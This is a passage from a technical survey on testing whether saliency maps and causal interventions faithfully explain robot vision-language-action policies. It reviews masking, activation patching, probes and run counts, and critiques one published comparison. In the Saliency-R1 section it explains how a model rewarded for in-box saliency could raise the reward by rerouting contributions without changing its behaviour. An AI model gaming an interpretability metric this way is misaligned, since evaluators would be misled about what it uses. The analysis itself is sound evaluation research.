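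Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that these rules can make scores useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. A one-feature example shows why. Let a robot's speed depend only on its distance x from a cup, with x = 1 now and a baseline of x = 0. With one feature, completeness alone fixes the score at the speed for x = 1 minus the speed for x = 0. Here are three possible policies:

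| Speed at distance x | Score at x = 1 | Effect of moving the cup slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | None |
| The gap between x and 0.5 | 0 | Speed changes by the same amount as x |
| x, up to a maximum of 0.5 | 0.5 | None |

The first two policies have the same score but respond differently when the cup moves, while the first and third respond identically despite having different scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree in every row because completeness requires it. Likewise, the credit that Integrated Gradients assigned to the obstacle for the delivery robot's braking doesn't predict how a small movement of the obstacle would affect the braking.

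The general theorem covers any model class rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, as most neural network classes are. For any behaviour near the current input and any score, the class contains a model that behaves that way and receives that score from every complete and linear method. So if someone uses the scores to decide whether a feature matters, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1, which is no better than flipping a coin.

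Trained networks may be nothing like the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods on them. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated Gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to random on images.

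The image result is less damaging to saliency maps than it sounds, because it concerns single pixels and people read a heatmap by region. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that the gradient perfectly identifies whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. For larger changes, they recommend defining the question and then running the model many times. They estimate that detecting whether a model uses a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs, which would be about 26 minutes for π0.5. Testing the effect of a cup takes far fewer runs, because the engineer can move the whole cup instead of searching through combinations of pixels.

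Agreement between unrelated methods still has some value. If gradients and two kinds of hiding all mark the poster, the result is unlikely to come from a programming error or the colour of the masking squares. If hiding the poster also changes the action more than random masks do, the policy is sensitive to that region, though it may not need the region.

### Agreement with people and object outlines

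A map with high scores on the cup does not prove that the policy uses the cup. One reason for doubt is that, in the navigation benchmark, the words people marked affected the agents' decisions less than those chosen by the best saliency method. For robot arms, VLA-Trace, by Shi and colleagues, measured where two policies' attention fell and what happened when objects disappeared.

The attention measure averages the attention from the action tokens to each image patch, then checks whether the patch with the most attention falls inside the simulator's outlines of the robot and the task objects. It did 96% of the time for OpenVLA, an older VLA that outputs actions as tokens, and 63% of the time for π0.5. This score alone would suggest that OpenVLA depends more on the objects.

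The masking experiment described earlier suggests the opposite. Painting over the target objects with the background colour in every camera view lowered average success by 76.45 percentage points for π0.5 but by only 47.75 points for OpenVLA.

However, the two measures cover different things. The outlines for the attention score include the robot, and the score comes from only one set of tasks, LIBERO-10, while the masking averages cover four. The table adds the results that make the comparison fairer, with success lost given in percentage points.

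| Measure | Region | Tasks | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention peak inside the outlines | Robot and objects | LIBERO-10 | 96% | 63% |
| Success lost | Target objects | Four sets | 47.75 | 76.45 |
| Success lost | Target objects | LIBERO-10 | 49.33 | 75.00 |
| Success lost | Whole robot | Four sets | 69.42 | 56.25 |
| Success lost | Whole robot | LIBERO-10 | 54.33 | 71.60 |

Restricting the masking to LIBERO-10 hardly changes the result for target objects. OpenVLA's success rate there fell from 54.33% to 5%, and π0.5's from 75% to zero. OpenVLA started with a lower success rate, so it had fewer points to lose, but its average loss over the four sets was also smaller as a share of the original rate, at 69% compared with 88% for π0.5. Other masks had smaller effects. Black masks lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 16 points and π0.5's by 46, while mosaic masks lowered them by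 14 and 29. The size of the drop therefore depended on the mask, but π0.5 lost more with each type.

Covering the whole robot reverses the order of the averages and makes OpenVLA fail almost every task. Its attention peak may therefore often lie on the robot, which it needs to see. If so, the attention map could be quite faithful, but it would be a mistake to treat a match with "robot or object" as evidence about the object. With outlines of the objects alone, OpenVLA's advantage nearly disappears. Their overlap with the top 10% of patches was 0.150 for OpenVLA and 0.138 for π0.5. The share of all attention inside the combined outlines was higher for π0.5, at 0.63 against 0.59.

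Shi and colleagues also cut the connections these attention maps come from, so that the action tokens could not draw on the image patches in any layer. π0.5's average success rate fell from 96.9% to 1.0%, but OpenVLA's fell only from 70.5% to 23.4%. OpenVLA still succeeded about a third as often as before because information about the image had already reached the words of its prompt. LIBERO-10 was the only set of tasks on which neither policy could manage without the connections.

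Outline scores also count any saliency on the background as a mistake. Covering the background with black lowered OpenVLA's performance by 30 points and π0.5's by about 25, so a faithful map of either policy might well mark some of the background. A mosaic over the background lowered performance by only 3 and 8 points, so part of the loss with black may have been a reaction to large black areas, which weakens this evidence.

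### Training a model to match the outlines

The match is even weaker evidence of a cause once a developer trains the model to produce it. *Saliency-R1* does this with vision-language models that answer questions about images. Training gives the model one reward for a correct answer, another for the right format, and a third equal to the share of its saliency inside a box that people have drawn around the relevant part of the image. On test images, the point with the highest saliency score fell inside the box 24.5% of the time for the original model, 32.6% after similar training without the saliency reward, and 38.6% after training with it.

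A model can earn the third reward by using the boxed region more, as the developers want, or through changes that affect only the map. The maps count each image patch's direct contribution to the answer and leave out contributions that pass through other tokens.

Suppose the box contributes 1 directly and the background contributes 3, so the reward is 0.25. If training reroutes the background's contribution through other tokens, the reward rises to 1, but the answer depends on the background exactly as before. An evaluator would therefore see a perfect match whether or not the training had worked.

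*Saliency-R1* accepts that its maps may be less faithful than those from gradients or masking, and cites earlier findings that indirect contributions are small. Those findings can't establish whether the maps are faithful for a model rewarded in training for having few direct contributions from outside the box. The deletion and insertion tests described earlier don't establish this either, because they used the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B model. Running them on the trained model would be much more informative.

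The accuracy results suggest that the training still taught the models to use the images better, as its developers hoped. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5 points higher than with similar training that left out the saliency reward, and a model trained on the saliency reward alone came within 0.6 points of the full version. The improved match with the boxes is not evidence that the models used the images better, because it would have improved whether or not they had learned this.

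Comparing saliency maps with outlines of the task objects is an easy way to decide what to test first, provided the policy wasn't trained to match those outlines. If almost none of the saliency falls on the task objects, either the policy has learned a shortcut or the map is bad, and both are worth investigating. The evaluator should also report what fraction of the image the outlines cover, because a random map's peak will fall inside them that fraction of the time.

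### Agreement with the story

People who say that a region matters usually also explain why, and the map then seems to confirm the explanation because it fits. Atrey and colleagues found the 46 claims about game-playing agents mentioned earlier in a review of 90 papers, and all 46 rest on the assumption that high scores show where the agent is focusing. Some of the explanations would be hard to test. For example, one paper said that an agent in a submarine game had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

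Atrey and colleagues recommend making such claims testable by splitting them into three parts: what is salient, what the agent has supposedly learned, and what behaviour results. For the robot in the invented kitchen, the claim would be that the poster's edge is salient because the policy has learned to locate the poster, and so the gripper goes to a fixed spot below it. Moving the poster would test this claim.

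They tested three such claims by changing the game's state instead of its pixels, so that the agent always saw a screen the game could produce. In Breakout, besides mirroring the bricks, they slid the whole brick pattern sideways. The saliency scores on the tunnel fell as it moved left and rose as it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the original saliency pattern. The high scores depended on where the tunnel was, so they were not evidence that the agent had a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

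Atrey and colleagues measured whether the saliency followed the tunnel, not whether the agent sent the ball there. An unfaithful map could fail to follow the tunnel even if the agent aimed at it perfectly. The experiment therefore shows that the map doesn't support the claim that the agent aims at the tunnel, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

Atrey and colleagues' second test also measured behaviour, this time in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Because the game always unfolds the same way, the agent might have learned to use the score to track its progress along its route. Atrey and colleagues reset the displayed score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died sooner, so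 the agent did depend on the display.

But the saliency of the score followed almost the same course throughout. For maps made by masking objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, so one accounted for less than 8% of the variation in the other. The maps correctly marked the score as important, but they could not show what the agent used it for, because they looked nearly the same whether the change did a little harm or a lot.

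The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, which seemed more salient than distant ones. Over 1,000 frames, one of the five enemies showed a modest correlation of −0.28 between its distance and its saliency. When Atrey and colleagues moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was only −0.03. Something else that varied during normal play, perhaps the part of the maze, had probably produced the original correlation.

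Written explanations have the same weakness. Some driving policies write out a reason before they choose a path. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) argue that a faithful reason must be consistent with the action, but a consistent reason need not be faithful, because the policy may compute its path without using the text. They compared two versions of a driving model on 200 scenes. The version with more training often predicted the expert driver's path more accurately, even when its written reasoning was no better or was worse. Similarly, a saliency map can fit an explanation of an action without being faithful. If a robot reaches for a cup because it has seen the cup, a good map should mark the cup, but a map can also mark the cup when the robot is responding to the poster.

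### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Researchers who use saliency maps can fairly argue that a map can be useful without proving anything. Atrey and colleagues agree, and conclude that maps are better for exploring an agent's behaviour than for explaining it. In Amidar, for example, the maps marked the displayed score, which gave researchers the idea of altering it.

The few well-tested claims in their survey show how this can work. In one, visualisations of a Pac-Man agent suggested that it had memorised positions in the maze. The researchers put an extra pellet beside a route the agent knew from training, and the agent went straight past it. In another, visualisations suggested that an agent playing the submarine game had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. The researchers watched several full games and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

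When a map wrongly marks an object, it usually wastes one experiment. Missing an object, such as the cup seen by two cameras, can be much worse because nobody thinks to test it. Some experiments should therefore test objects with low scores, hiding each one in every camera view at once.

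## Testing causal claims in full task runs

A saliency map can suggest which object matters, but testing that claim means changing the object in the scene and running the task.

### From a map to a prediction that can fail

For the robot in the invented kitchen, an evaluator can test the claim that the policy uses the poster to aim the gripper as follows:

1. Name the object and the behaviour it is supposed to control. Here, the poster's position determines where the gripper closes.
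2. Write down the expected result before running anything, along with a result that would count against the claim. If the poster moves 10 centimetres to the right and the cup stays put, the gripper should close about 10 centimetres further right. A shift of less than 2 centimetres would count against the claim.
3. Choose a comparison object, such as a wall clock of similar size with low saliency, and plan to move it by the same distance. If any change to the wall disturbs the policy, moving the clock will disturb it too.
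4. Check that the task is still possible, with the cup visible and within reach.
5. Run the task in the original scene, with the poster moved and with the clock moved, using the same starting positions and noise draws each time.
6. Record where the gripper closes as well as whether the robot picks up the cup.

The last step matters because a robot can fail for many reasons. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested ten policies on simulated tasks that changed partway through. After the target block moved, only 27 of the 150 failed runs passed through its old position, so the arm returning there does not explain most of the failures. Measuring position also takes fewer runs. If the closing point normally varies with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, ten runs per scene will measure the shift to within about 2 centimetres.

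Pakdamansavoji also included runs in which nothing changed, to check that the simulator could reproduce a recording. Of 293 such runs, 290 had the same outcome as the original for every instruction. The timing of a change also mattered. Changes to what the robot saw, such as camera noise, lowered the success rate by 5.4 percentage points less when they began mid-motion than when they were present from the start of the instruction. A prediction should therefore specify when the change happens.

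### Why the effect on one action can mislead

A single-step test changes the input and measures the next action or chunk of actions. In a rollout, each action changes the next camera image, so the policy may correct an error or add to it.

Suppose hiding a cup pushes the gripper 5 centimetres off its path at one decision, and the policy corrects half of the remaining error at each later decision. After five more decisions, the error is 0.16 centimetres. Hiding a shelf edge shifts every action by just 0.5 centimetres, but always in the same direction, and leaves the policy unable to correct the error, so the gripper is 10 centimetres off after 20 decisions. A single-step test would score the cup ten times higher than the shelf edge, although only hiding the shelf edge makes the robot miss.

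Real policies show both patterns. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) replaced policies' internal activations with versions rebuilt by sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct activations from a small number of active features. At one layer of OpenVLA, the rebuilt activations captured 99.9% of the variance, yet success fell from 68% to zero. OpenVLA chooses each action value from 256 options, so a small error can make it choose the wrong one, and the errors then compound. In most failed runs the arm almost stopped, so the camera view stayed the same and gave the policy no new information to get the arm moving again. With the same replacement, π0.5 still succeeded in at least 95% of runs at every layer tested.

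By contrast, Jin and colleagues amplified single features inside π0.5 and made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher in one task and 7.2 in another. The robot still succeeded in all 30 trials of the first task and all 20 of the second, so the success rate alone would not have shown the change.

Testing on recorded demonstrations can hide a serious problem. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) describes a policy that had no information about the state of its own arm. Its actions matched the demonstrations about as well as usual, but it completed only 2.0% of a set of long tasks. At each step of a recorded test, the policy starts from a good position taken from a successful run, so the test cannot show what happens once the arm drifts.

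### How an effect spreads through a run

*IMPACT-VLA*, published in September 2026, measures how an input affects the whole task. It divides one successful run into phases wherever the robot's movement changes markedly. The policy, OpenVLA-OFT, has four inputs: an outside camera, a wrist camera, the state of the arm and the instruction. Each input in each phase is a block. To remove a block, the procedure replaces that input during that phase with an average image, an average arm state or an empty instruction, then runs the task again from the beginning. All later images come from the altered run, so removing a block can also affect later phases.

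Each block's score is its Shapley value, estimated from 128 random orders of the blocks. A task with five phases has 20 blocks, so scoring them takes 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs.

The study then compared this ranking with others on 30 simulated tasks. The scores below summarise the results for the top one to five blocks. Higher is better in both columns.

| How the blocks were ranked | Success lost by replacing the top blocks | Success regained by keeping only the top blocks |
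|---|---|---|
| Shapley values from full runs | 0.810 | 0.104 |
| Replacing one block at a time in full runs | 0.780 | 0.017 |
| Immediate change in the action | 0.670 | 0.030 |
| Random order | 0.278 | 0.005 |

Ranking blocks by the immediate change in the action was much better than chance, but clearly worse than using Shapley values from full runs. Replacing one block at a time did about as well as Shapley values at finding what the task needed. This method requires only 21 conditions for a task with 20 blocks, though each condition needs repeated runs, and it is a sensible first choice unless the evaluator expects inputs to duplicate each other.

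Duplication did occur. For pairs of blocks that seemed partly redundant, replacing the earlier block increased the later block's average contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. The gripper's distance from its original path also grew from 2.4 to 10.5 centimetres during the run. But a large deviation doesn't always mean failure. In 62.5% of the qualifying redundant pairs, averaged over tasks, the later input helped rescue the task without bringing the arm back to its original path.

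These results cover one policy and one reference run per task. Each block is also a whole camera, so the study can't show whether a saliency map highlights the right object within an image.

### What each change can show

Different changes to the same object test different claims about it.

| Change | What it can show | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an object | Whether the robot needs it | The scene now looks unfamiliar |
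| Move it | Whether the robot's movement follows its position | The new position is harder to reach |
| Recolour it | Whether its colour matters | The new colour was rare in training |
| Swap it for another object | Whether its identity matters or only its position | The new object needs a different grasp |
| Freeze one camera | Whether the policy needs up-to-date images from that view | The frozen image contradicts the other inputs |
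| Edit the instruction | Whether the words direct the robot | The scene already reveals the task |
| Patch internal activations | Whether information at that point in the network can change the behaviour | The patched state may never occur naturally |

In the kitchen, removing the poster could show only that the robot's behavior depends on something about that part of the wall. If the gripper follows both the poster and a blank sheet of the same size, the policy doesn't depend on the picture and is probably using an edge. Painting over an object in the camera images, as Shi and colleagues did, is easier than changing the scene but can produce images unlike those in the training data.

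The effect of editing an instruction depends on how much the scene reveals about the task. *DERAIL* (2026), a study of robots whose instructions change partway through a task, replaced the instruction with "remain still". OpenVLA-OFT still completed the original task in 96.2% of runs on LIBERO-Object, but in only 9.2% on LIBERO-Goal, where every task uses the same scene. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that π0.5 did a task in 96.7% of 30 runs when told *not* to do it. To test whether the instruction directs the robot, an evaluator should use a scene that allows several tasks and ask for a different one.

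Success rates can also include accidental successes. When *DERAIL* replaced every camera image with a plain colour, success fell to 1.9% or less for all five policies tested. Most of the remaining successes came from π0 and π0.5 drifting towards a stove and knocking its knob, which counted as turning the stove on.

### Necessary and sufficient inputs

An input is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour still occurs when all other inputs are removed.

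*DERAIL* tested both properties on a task in which the robot puts a bowl on a plate. It started OpenVLA-OFT from 20 configurations, with the gripper already partway to the bowl, and instructed it to "remain still". The table shows how often the robot moved at least 5 centimetres closer to the bowl and how often it lifted the bowl more than 2 centimetres.

| Camera images | Approached the bowl | Lifted the bowl |
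|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Only the robot and bowl visible | 16 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Both cameras frozen at their initial images | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Robot hidden in the outside view, wrist view frozen | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The robot and the bowl were therefore usually enough visual input for the familiar movement. The background, the other objects and even the plate were mostly unnecessary at this stage. With only 20 starts, 17 of which led to a lift, the 95% interval for the lift rate is 64% to 95%, so the background could still matter in a sizeable minority of cases.

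The result with frozen cameras is harder to interpret. Freezing the images removed the current view of the gripper, but it also made them conflict with the policy's information about the state of its arm, and either could have stopped the movement. A further test kept the images normal and raised the arm's usual starting position by 5 or 10 centimetres. The robot never lifted the bowl, and all 40 runs ended closest to the demonstrated paths for turning on the stove. Seeing the bowl was evidently not enough for the policy to lift it when the gripper and bowl were in an unfamiliar arrangement.

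One objection is that OpenVLA-OFT had never learned what "remain still" means. *DERAIL* addressed this by training the model on 100 examples of staying still, mixed with ordinary demonstrations. Even so, when the instruction changed to "remain still" partway through a task, the gripper ended up an average of 23.2 centimetres away after 100 steps, over 50 runs.

### Patching internal activations

Activation patching changes a policy's internal state instead of the scene. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, used it in October to find where language affects the actions of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They ran each policy with the correct instruction and again with a corrupted one, such as "left" changed to "right". They then repeated the corrupted run but replaced the activations at one layer with those from the correct run. If M measures the error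 in the predicted action, the effect of the patch is:

effect = M(corrupted run with the correct activations restored at one layer) − M(corrupted run)

A large fall in the error means restoring this layer is enough to undo much of the damage. Testing whether the layer is necessary requires the reverse patch, which puts corrupted activations into the correct run.

Each patch needs a separate run, so researchers often use a cheaper approximation called attribution patching. It multiplies the difference between the two sets of activations by the gradient of M in the corrupted run:

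effect ≈ (correct activations − corrupted activations) · gradient of M

Attribution patching then estimates the effects for every layer with two forward passes and one backward pass. The approximation fails when the gradient changes between the two states. In the earlier delivery robot example, the brake command was min(x, 1). If x is 2 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the correct one, actually patching in the correct value lowers the command from 1 to 0.5. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect.

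The approximate and true effects had a correlation of 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 for π0.5, where the approximation was almost useless. The largest discrepancies came from reversed directions, but when Wulff and Cangelosi excluded those, the rank correlation rose only to 0.251. Anyone using the gradient approximation on a new policy should first check it against real patches at a sample of layers.

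Wulff and Cangelosi used 10,000 recorded steps and no rollouts, and compared every prediction with the original demonstration. They acknowledge that their results can therefore show that language affects the next action, but not that the robot follows the changed instruction.

Grant and colleagues extended patching to full rollouts. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and wrote them into two late layers of its action expert throughout a different task in a different scene. Over 1,968 simulated runs, the actions resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the current one 99.6% of the time, excluding near-ties. On a physical arm, the patched robot performed the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without a patch, and did so in only one of 48 runs with random patches of the same size.

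Grant and colleagues moved the target object by 10 to 15 centimetres. Without the patch, the arm went to the object's new position. With the patch, it went to the recorded position in all 50 runs. They conclude that the policy ties its movements to fixed coordinates. That seems too strong, because the patch overwrote activations at all 50 action positions in the last two of the expert's 18 layers. Replacing so much of the final computation could make the arm repeat a recorded movement even if the policy normally tracks objects. The experiment shows that the late activations are enough to produce a movement, but not how the policy normally chooses one.

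### Information that a policy holds without using

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a policy's activations, can often detect information that has little influence on the policy's behaviour. In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues trained probes to identify the object named in the instruction, using 60 combinations of scene and target from LIBERO-Object. The probes were almost perfectly accurate for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

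Yet GR00T N1.7, like π0.5 in the earlier results, rarely went for the requested object when it differed from the scene's usual target. In simulation, GR00T N1.7 went for the requested object in 1.3% of trials and the usual one in 96.5%. On physical robots, π0.5 went for the requested object in 10.8% of trials and the usual one in 80.8%.

The probes' accuracy may show little more than that the network retained the object's name, since they read activations at the positions of the instruction's words, which include that name. A saliency map can similarly highlight an object without showing that the policy uses its location to choose an action. In the earlier reaching tests, attention shifted to the moved object, but the arm mostly went elsewhere.

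*DERAIL* suggests where the influence may weaken. In one run of π0.5, when the gripper neared a bottle, the differences between four instructions stayed almost as strong in the language model but became much weaker in the action expert. This evidence covers only two moments on a single path, and Jiang and colleagues don't claim to have found the cause of the failure they measured. The encoded goal can still have an effect in other conditions. When Grant and colleagues removed the instruction and edited the activations at its position, they restored the choice of goal in four of five policies, while matched random edits did not.

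### How many runs a test needs

Small tests can detect only large differences in success. If the success rate is near 50% and each condition has n independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √(0.25/n + 0.25/n) = 1.96 × √(0.5/n)

When success rates are near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two conditions is about 20 percentage points with 50 runs per condition, 10 points with 200 and 5 points with 800. A real effect as large as the margin would go undetected about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point effect, an evaluator needs about 390 runs per condition.

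Matching the runs makes the estimate more precise. Suppose there are 200 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair have the same starting positions and noise. The policy succeeds only in the unchanged scene in 16% of pairs, and only in the changed scene in 6%. The difference is again 10 points, but the margin of error falls to about 6 points because pairs with the same outcome add no random variation to the difference.

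A large number of runs can also make an experiment seem to cover more than it does. Some of the 500-run results from Grant and colleagues come from ten tasks with 50 runs each, and every run of a task starts from the same state. These results measure success precisely in those ten layouts but are much weaker evidence about others. Even a large, varied benchmark may not be enough to answer a question about one policy. Pakdamansavoji used 1,526 new cases per policy but, for any single policy, had only about a 25% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between the timing effects of two kinds of change. The study's main conclusions therefore concern the ten policies as a group.

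### When full runs are impractical

On a physical robot, 200 runs in each of two conditions would take more than 13 hours at two minutes per run, including scene resets. Testing six objects against a shared baseline would take about 47 hours. Some changes are also unsafe. Jin and colleagues limited how strongly they altered π0.5's features on a real arm because poorly chosen changes could cause large, sudden movements.

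Single-step tests are still useful for finding candidates among hundreds of image regions and for measuring how sensitive the next action is to each input. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models*, replaced either the camera images or the arm state with zeros at each step and measured the change in the action. For the policy X-VLA, the images accounted for 29.6% of the combined change on LIBERO and 93.4% in another simulated environment. This is good evidence that the policy's sensitivity varies between environments, but it doesn't show which input the task needs.

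A single-step test can be enough to predict a full run when it finds exactly no effect. If hiding a region leaves every executed action in a recorded run unchanged, with the same noise draws, then a new run with that region hidden would follow the same path in a deterministic simulator, because each identical action leads to an identical next state. Small effects don't allow this conclusion, because they can accumulate.

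Short rollouts are a good compromise when the claim concerns one part of a task. An evaluator can start from a saved simulator state just before the grasp, change the object and stop once the gripper closes. The *DERAIL* bowl test similarly used 60-step runs, long enough to see whether the robot lifted the bowl but not whether it would have put it on the plate.

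## A published comparison on a robot policy, and how to run a better one

Zhang and colleagues compared the faithfulness and stability of ISS, attention maps and token-norm maps, using π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks. They fine-tuned the policy on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 of the tasks, such as closing a jar or opening a drawer. The policy then succeeded in 59% of trials on those tasks and 24% on the other 23. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ISS was the best of the three methods, but some of their choices make its lead look clearer than it is.

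### The three experiments

The stability test used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues first added noise to whole images and kept the 200 episodes, about 5%, in which the policy's action changed least. They then added noise to the nuisance regions only and computed the cosine similarity between the saliency maps for the clean and noisy images.

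To test faithfulness, which they call fidelity, they took 1,000 random episodes and altered the nuisance regions in three ways: adding a rough texture, warping the picture and blurring random patches. They then correlated the change in each method's map with the squared change in the action. A high correlation means the map changes most when the action does.

| Measure | ISS | Attention | Token norm |
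|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of clean and noisy maps | 0.995 | 0.959 | 0.999 |
| Squared change in the action, same test | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Fidelity, first perturbation | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Fidelity, second perturbation | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Fidelity, third perturbation | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The paper lists the perturbations in more than one order, so it is unclear which fidelity figure belongs to which perturbation. A separate result of 0.79 for warping on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the first figure is for warping.

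The third experiment used only ISS and produced the −0.77 correlation mentioned earlier between task success and the share of the map's top 10% that fell in nuisance regions.

### Token norm had the most stable maps

ISS comes out ahead in the stability test only because Zhang and colleagues plot cosine similarity against the change in the action and look for the best balance. But the change in the action depends on the policy and the images, not on the saliency method, so all three methods should have had the same change on the same frames with the same noise. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why the change is more than five times as large for token norm. They may have used different episodes or noise for each method, or π0.5's own random starting noise may have differed. The larger change shouldn't count against token norm, whose maps stayed the most similar even though the actions changed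 more.

Choosing episodes in which the action barely changed is defensible, because a changed map can be a fault only when the action stays the same. But the result then applies only to the 5% of episodes in which noise disturbed π0.5 least, and the maps may well be less stable in the other 95%.

The cosine of 0.995 for ISS is also uninformative, because an ISS-type map with no information about the policy would score about the same. If every mask changed the action by the same amount, each cell's score would be proportional to the number of masks that blurred it. That number has a mean of 70 and a variance of 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21. The squared coefficient of variation is 21 / 70² = 0.0043, so the expected cosine between two independent draws of 100 masks is 1 / 1.0043, or 0.996. This calculation is not in the study. If Zhang and colleagues used the same masks for the clean and noisy images,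 the uninformative map would score exactly 1. The real ISS maps may have been stable too, but testing this would require subtracting each map's average before computing the cosine.

One example from the comparison suggests that the highest-scoring areas of the saliency map can shift a good deal. At a single moment in the jar-closing task, the nuisance share in the front view was 0.24 with added texture, 0.29 with noise and 0.56 with warping.

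### What the fidelity scores measure

The fidelity test measures only whether the map and the action change together, not whether the map marks the right region. The earlier robot, whose sideways movement is always 0.8 times the cup's position plus 0.2 times the shelf's, has a perfectly faithful gradient map. That map never changes, so its correlation with the change in action is undefined. A map that jumped to the wrong object whenever the action changed would score very well.

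The test also suits ISS unusually well. An ISS map is an average of squared changes in the action, and the test compares changes in that map with another squared change in the action. The attention and token-norm maps come from the vision encoder, so they don't involve the action. Comparing ISS with ordinary occlusion or with attention times gradient would have been much more informative.

Even so, the two encoder methods had correlations of 0.33 to 0.64, probably because some perturbations altered the image more than others, and larger alterations change both the encoder's output and the action more. If the size of the alteration had a correlation of 0.8 with both the change in the map and the change in the action, that alone could produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between the two changes. An evaluator can remove this effect by comparing episodes in which the image changed by the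 same amount.

Another concern is that the blurred-patch test could give ISS an extra advantage, because it copies the ISS masks exactly, with the same 7 by 7 grid, blur and probability of keeping a cell. This doesn't seem to have happened. ISS's lead over attention was about the same in all three tests (0.14, 0.15 and 0.16), including the texture and warping tests, which don't resemble its masks.

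Chance is a less likely explanation for the lead, though the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the 1,000 episodes were independent, the 95% interval for the 0.78 would be 0.75 to 0.80. If episodes of the same task were nearly identical, there would be only 41 independent units and the interval would be 0.62 to 0.88. The correct width is somewhere between these two. Because all the methods were tested on the same kinds of change, an interval for the difference between them would be more useful than a separate interval for each.

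### Nuisance regions and success

Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation of −0.77 from 205 points, one for each of the 41 tasks under each of five random seeds. The seeds add very little information, since the success rate was identical across all five on 13 of the 18 familiar tasks. Treating the points as independent gives a 95% interval of −0.82 to −0.71. Counting each task once widens it to about −0.87 to −0.61, but even −0.61 is a strong correlation.

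They tried five cutoffs, from the top 1% of the map to the top 20%, and reported the 10% cutoff because it gave the strongest correlation. Choosing the cutoff this way makes the result slightly optimistic, although they say the correlation was only a little weaker at the extremes.

Familiarity can't explain the whole correlation either. According to their success rates, whether a task was familiar has a correlation of only 0.49 with success. If the nuisance share did nothing more than separate familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones, its own correlation with success could not be stronger than that. Treating −0.77 as the correlation between task averages, the pooled correlation within the two groups must be −0.68 or stronger. (These figures are again not in the study.)

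Object size is a harder problem. The top 10% of a 7 by 7 grid is about five cells. If the policy relies entirely on a cup that fills one cell, noise determines which other four cells make the top 10%. If 60% of the remaining cells are background, the expected nuisance share is 4 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.48, even though the background does not affect the policy. An object that fills five cells would give a share of zero. Tasks with small parts also tend to be difficult. π0.5 never succeeded in putting a ring on a peg, hanging cups on a holder or sorting shapes, even though all three tasks were in its training data. A simple check would be to correlate success with the fraction of each image that is background, without a saliency map. If that correlation is also close to −0.77, ISS adds little beyond the background fraction.

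Failure could also raise the nuisance share. The maps seem to come from the same runs as the success rates, and a robot that has missed its target may spend the rest of the run with the gripper over an empty part of the table. Computing the nuisance share from only the first few frames of each run, before the robot has succeeded or failed, would make it a prediction of the outcome.

Anyone repeating the experiment also has to choose among three conflicting definitions. The main text takes the smallest set of regions that hold the top k% of the total saliency, one appendix takes the highest-scoring pixels, and another uses the share of all saliency in the background. The last is especially sensitive to the constant that ISS adds to every cell. In the earlier example, the cup's cell scores 1 and the other 48 score 0.7. If 30 of the 48 are background, the share is 21 / 34.6 = 0.61, but subtracting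 0.7 from every cell reduces it to zero.

### How the masks were chosen

Zhang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of the number of masks and the probability of keeping a cell, and chose the one that changed the action least. Their project page presents this as evidence that the masks don't prevent the policy from producing correct actions. But masks that hide nothing would do best by this standard, and ISS works only if hiding something important changes the action.

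The number of masks shouldn't affect the average change, because the expected average is the same for 50 masks as for 200. Yet with half the cells kept, the average ranged from 0.0044 for 100 masks to 0.0066 for 200. Differences of this size probably come from which episodes were sampled, so the chosen setting has little support, and ISS might do better with another.

### What survives

The experiments support the narrower conclusion that ISS follows changes in π0.5's actions better than two maps taken from its vision encoder do. This advantage is useful and held for three kinds of background change. The results don't show that ISS is more stable than token norm, that it marks the right regions, or that it beats methods whose maps depend on the action.

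The nuisance share is the more interesting result because, across these 41 tasks, it was strongly related to success in a way that familiarity alone can't explain. It would be worth testing on a second policy while accounting for object size.

### A better procedure

An evaluator could run a fairer comparison on the same policy as follows:

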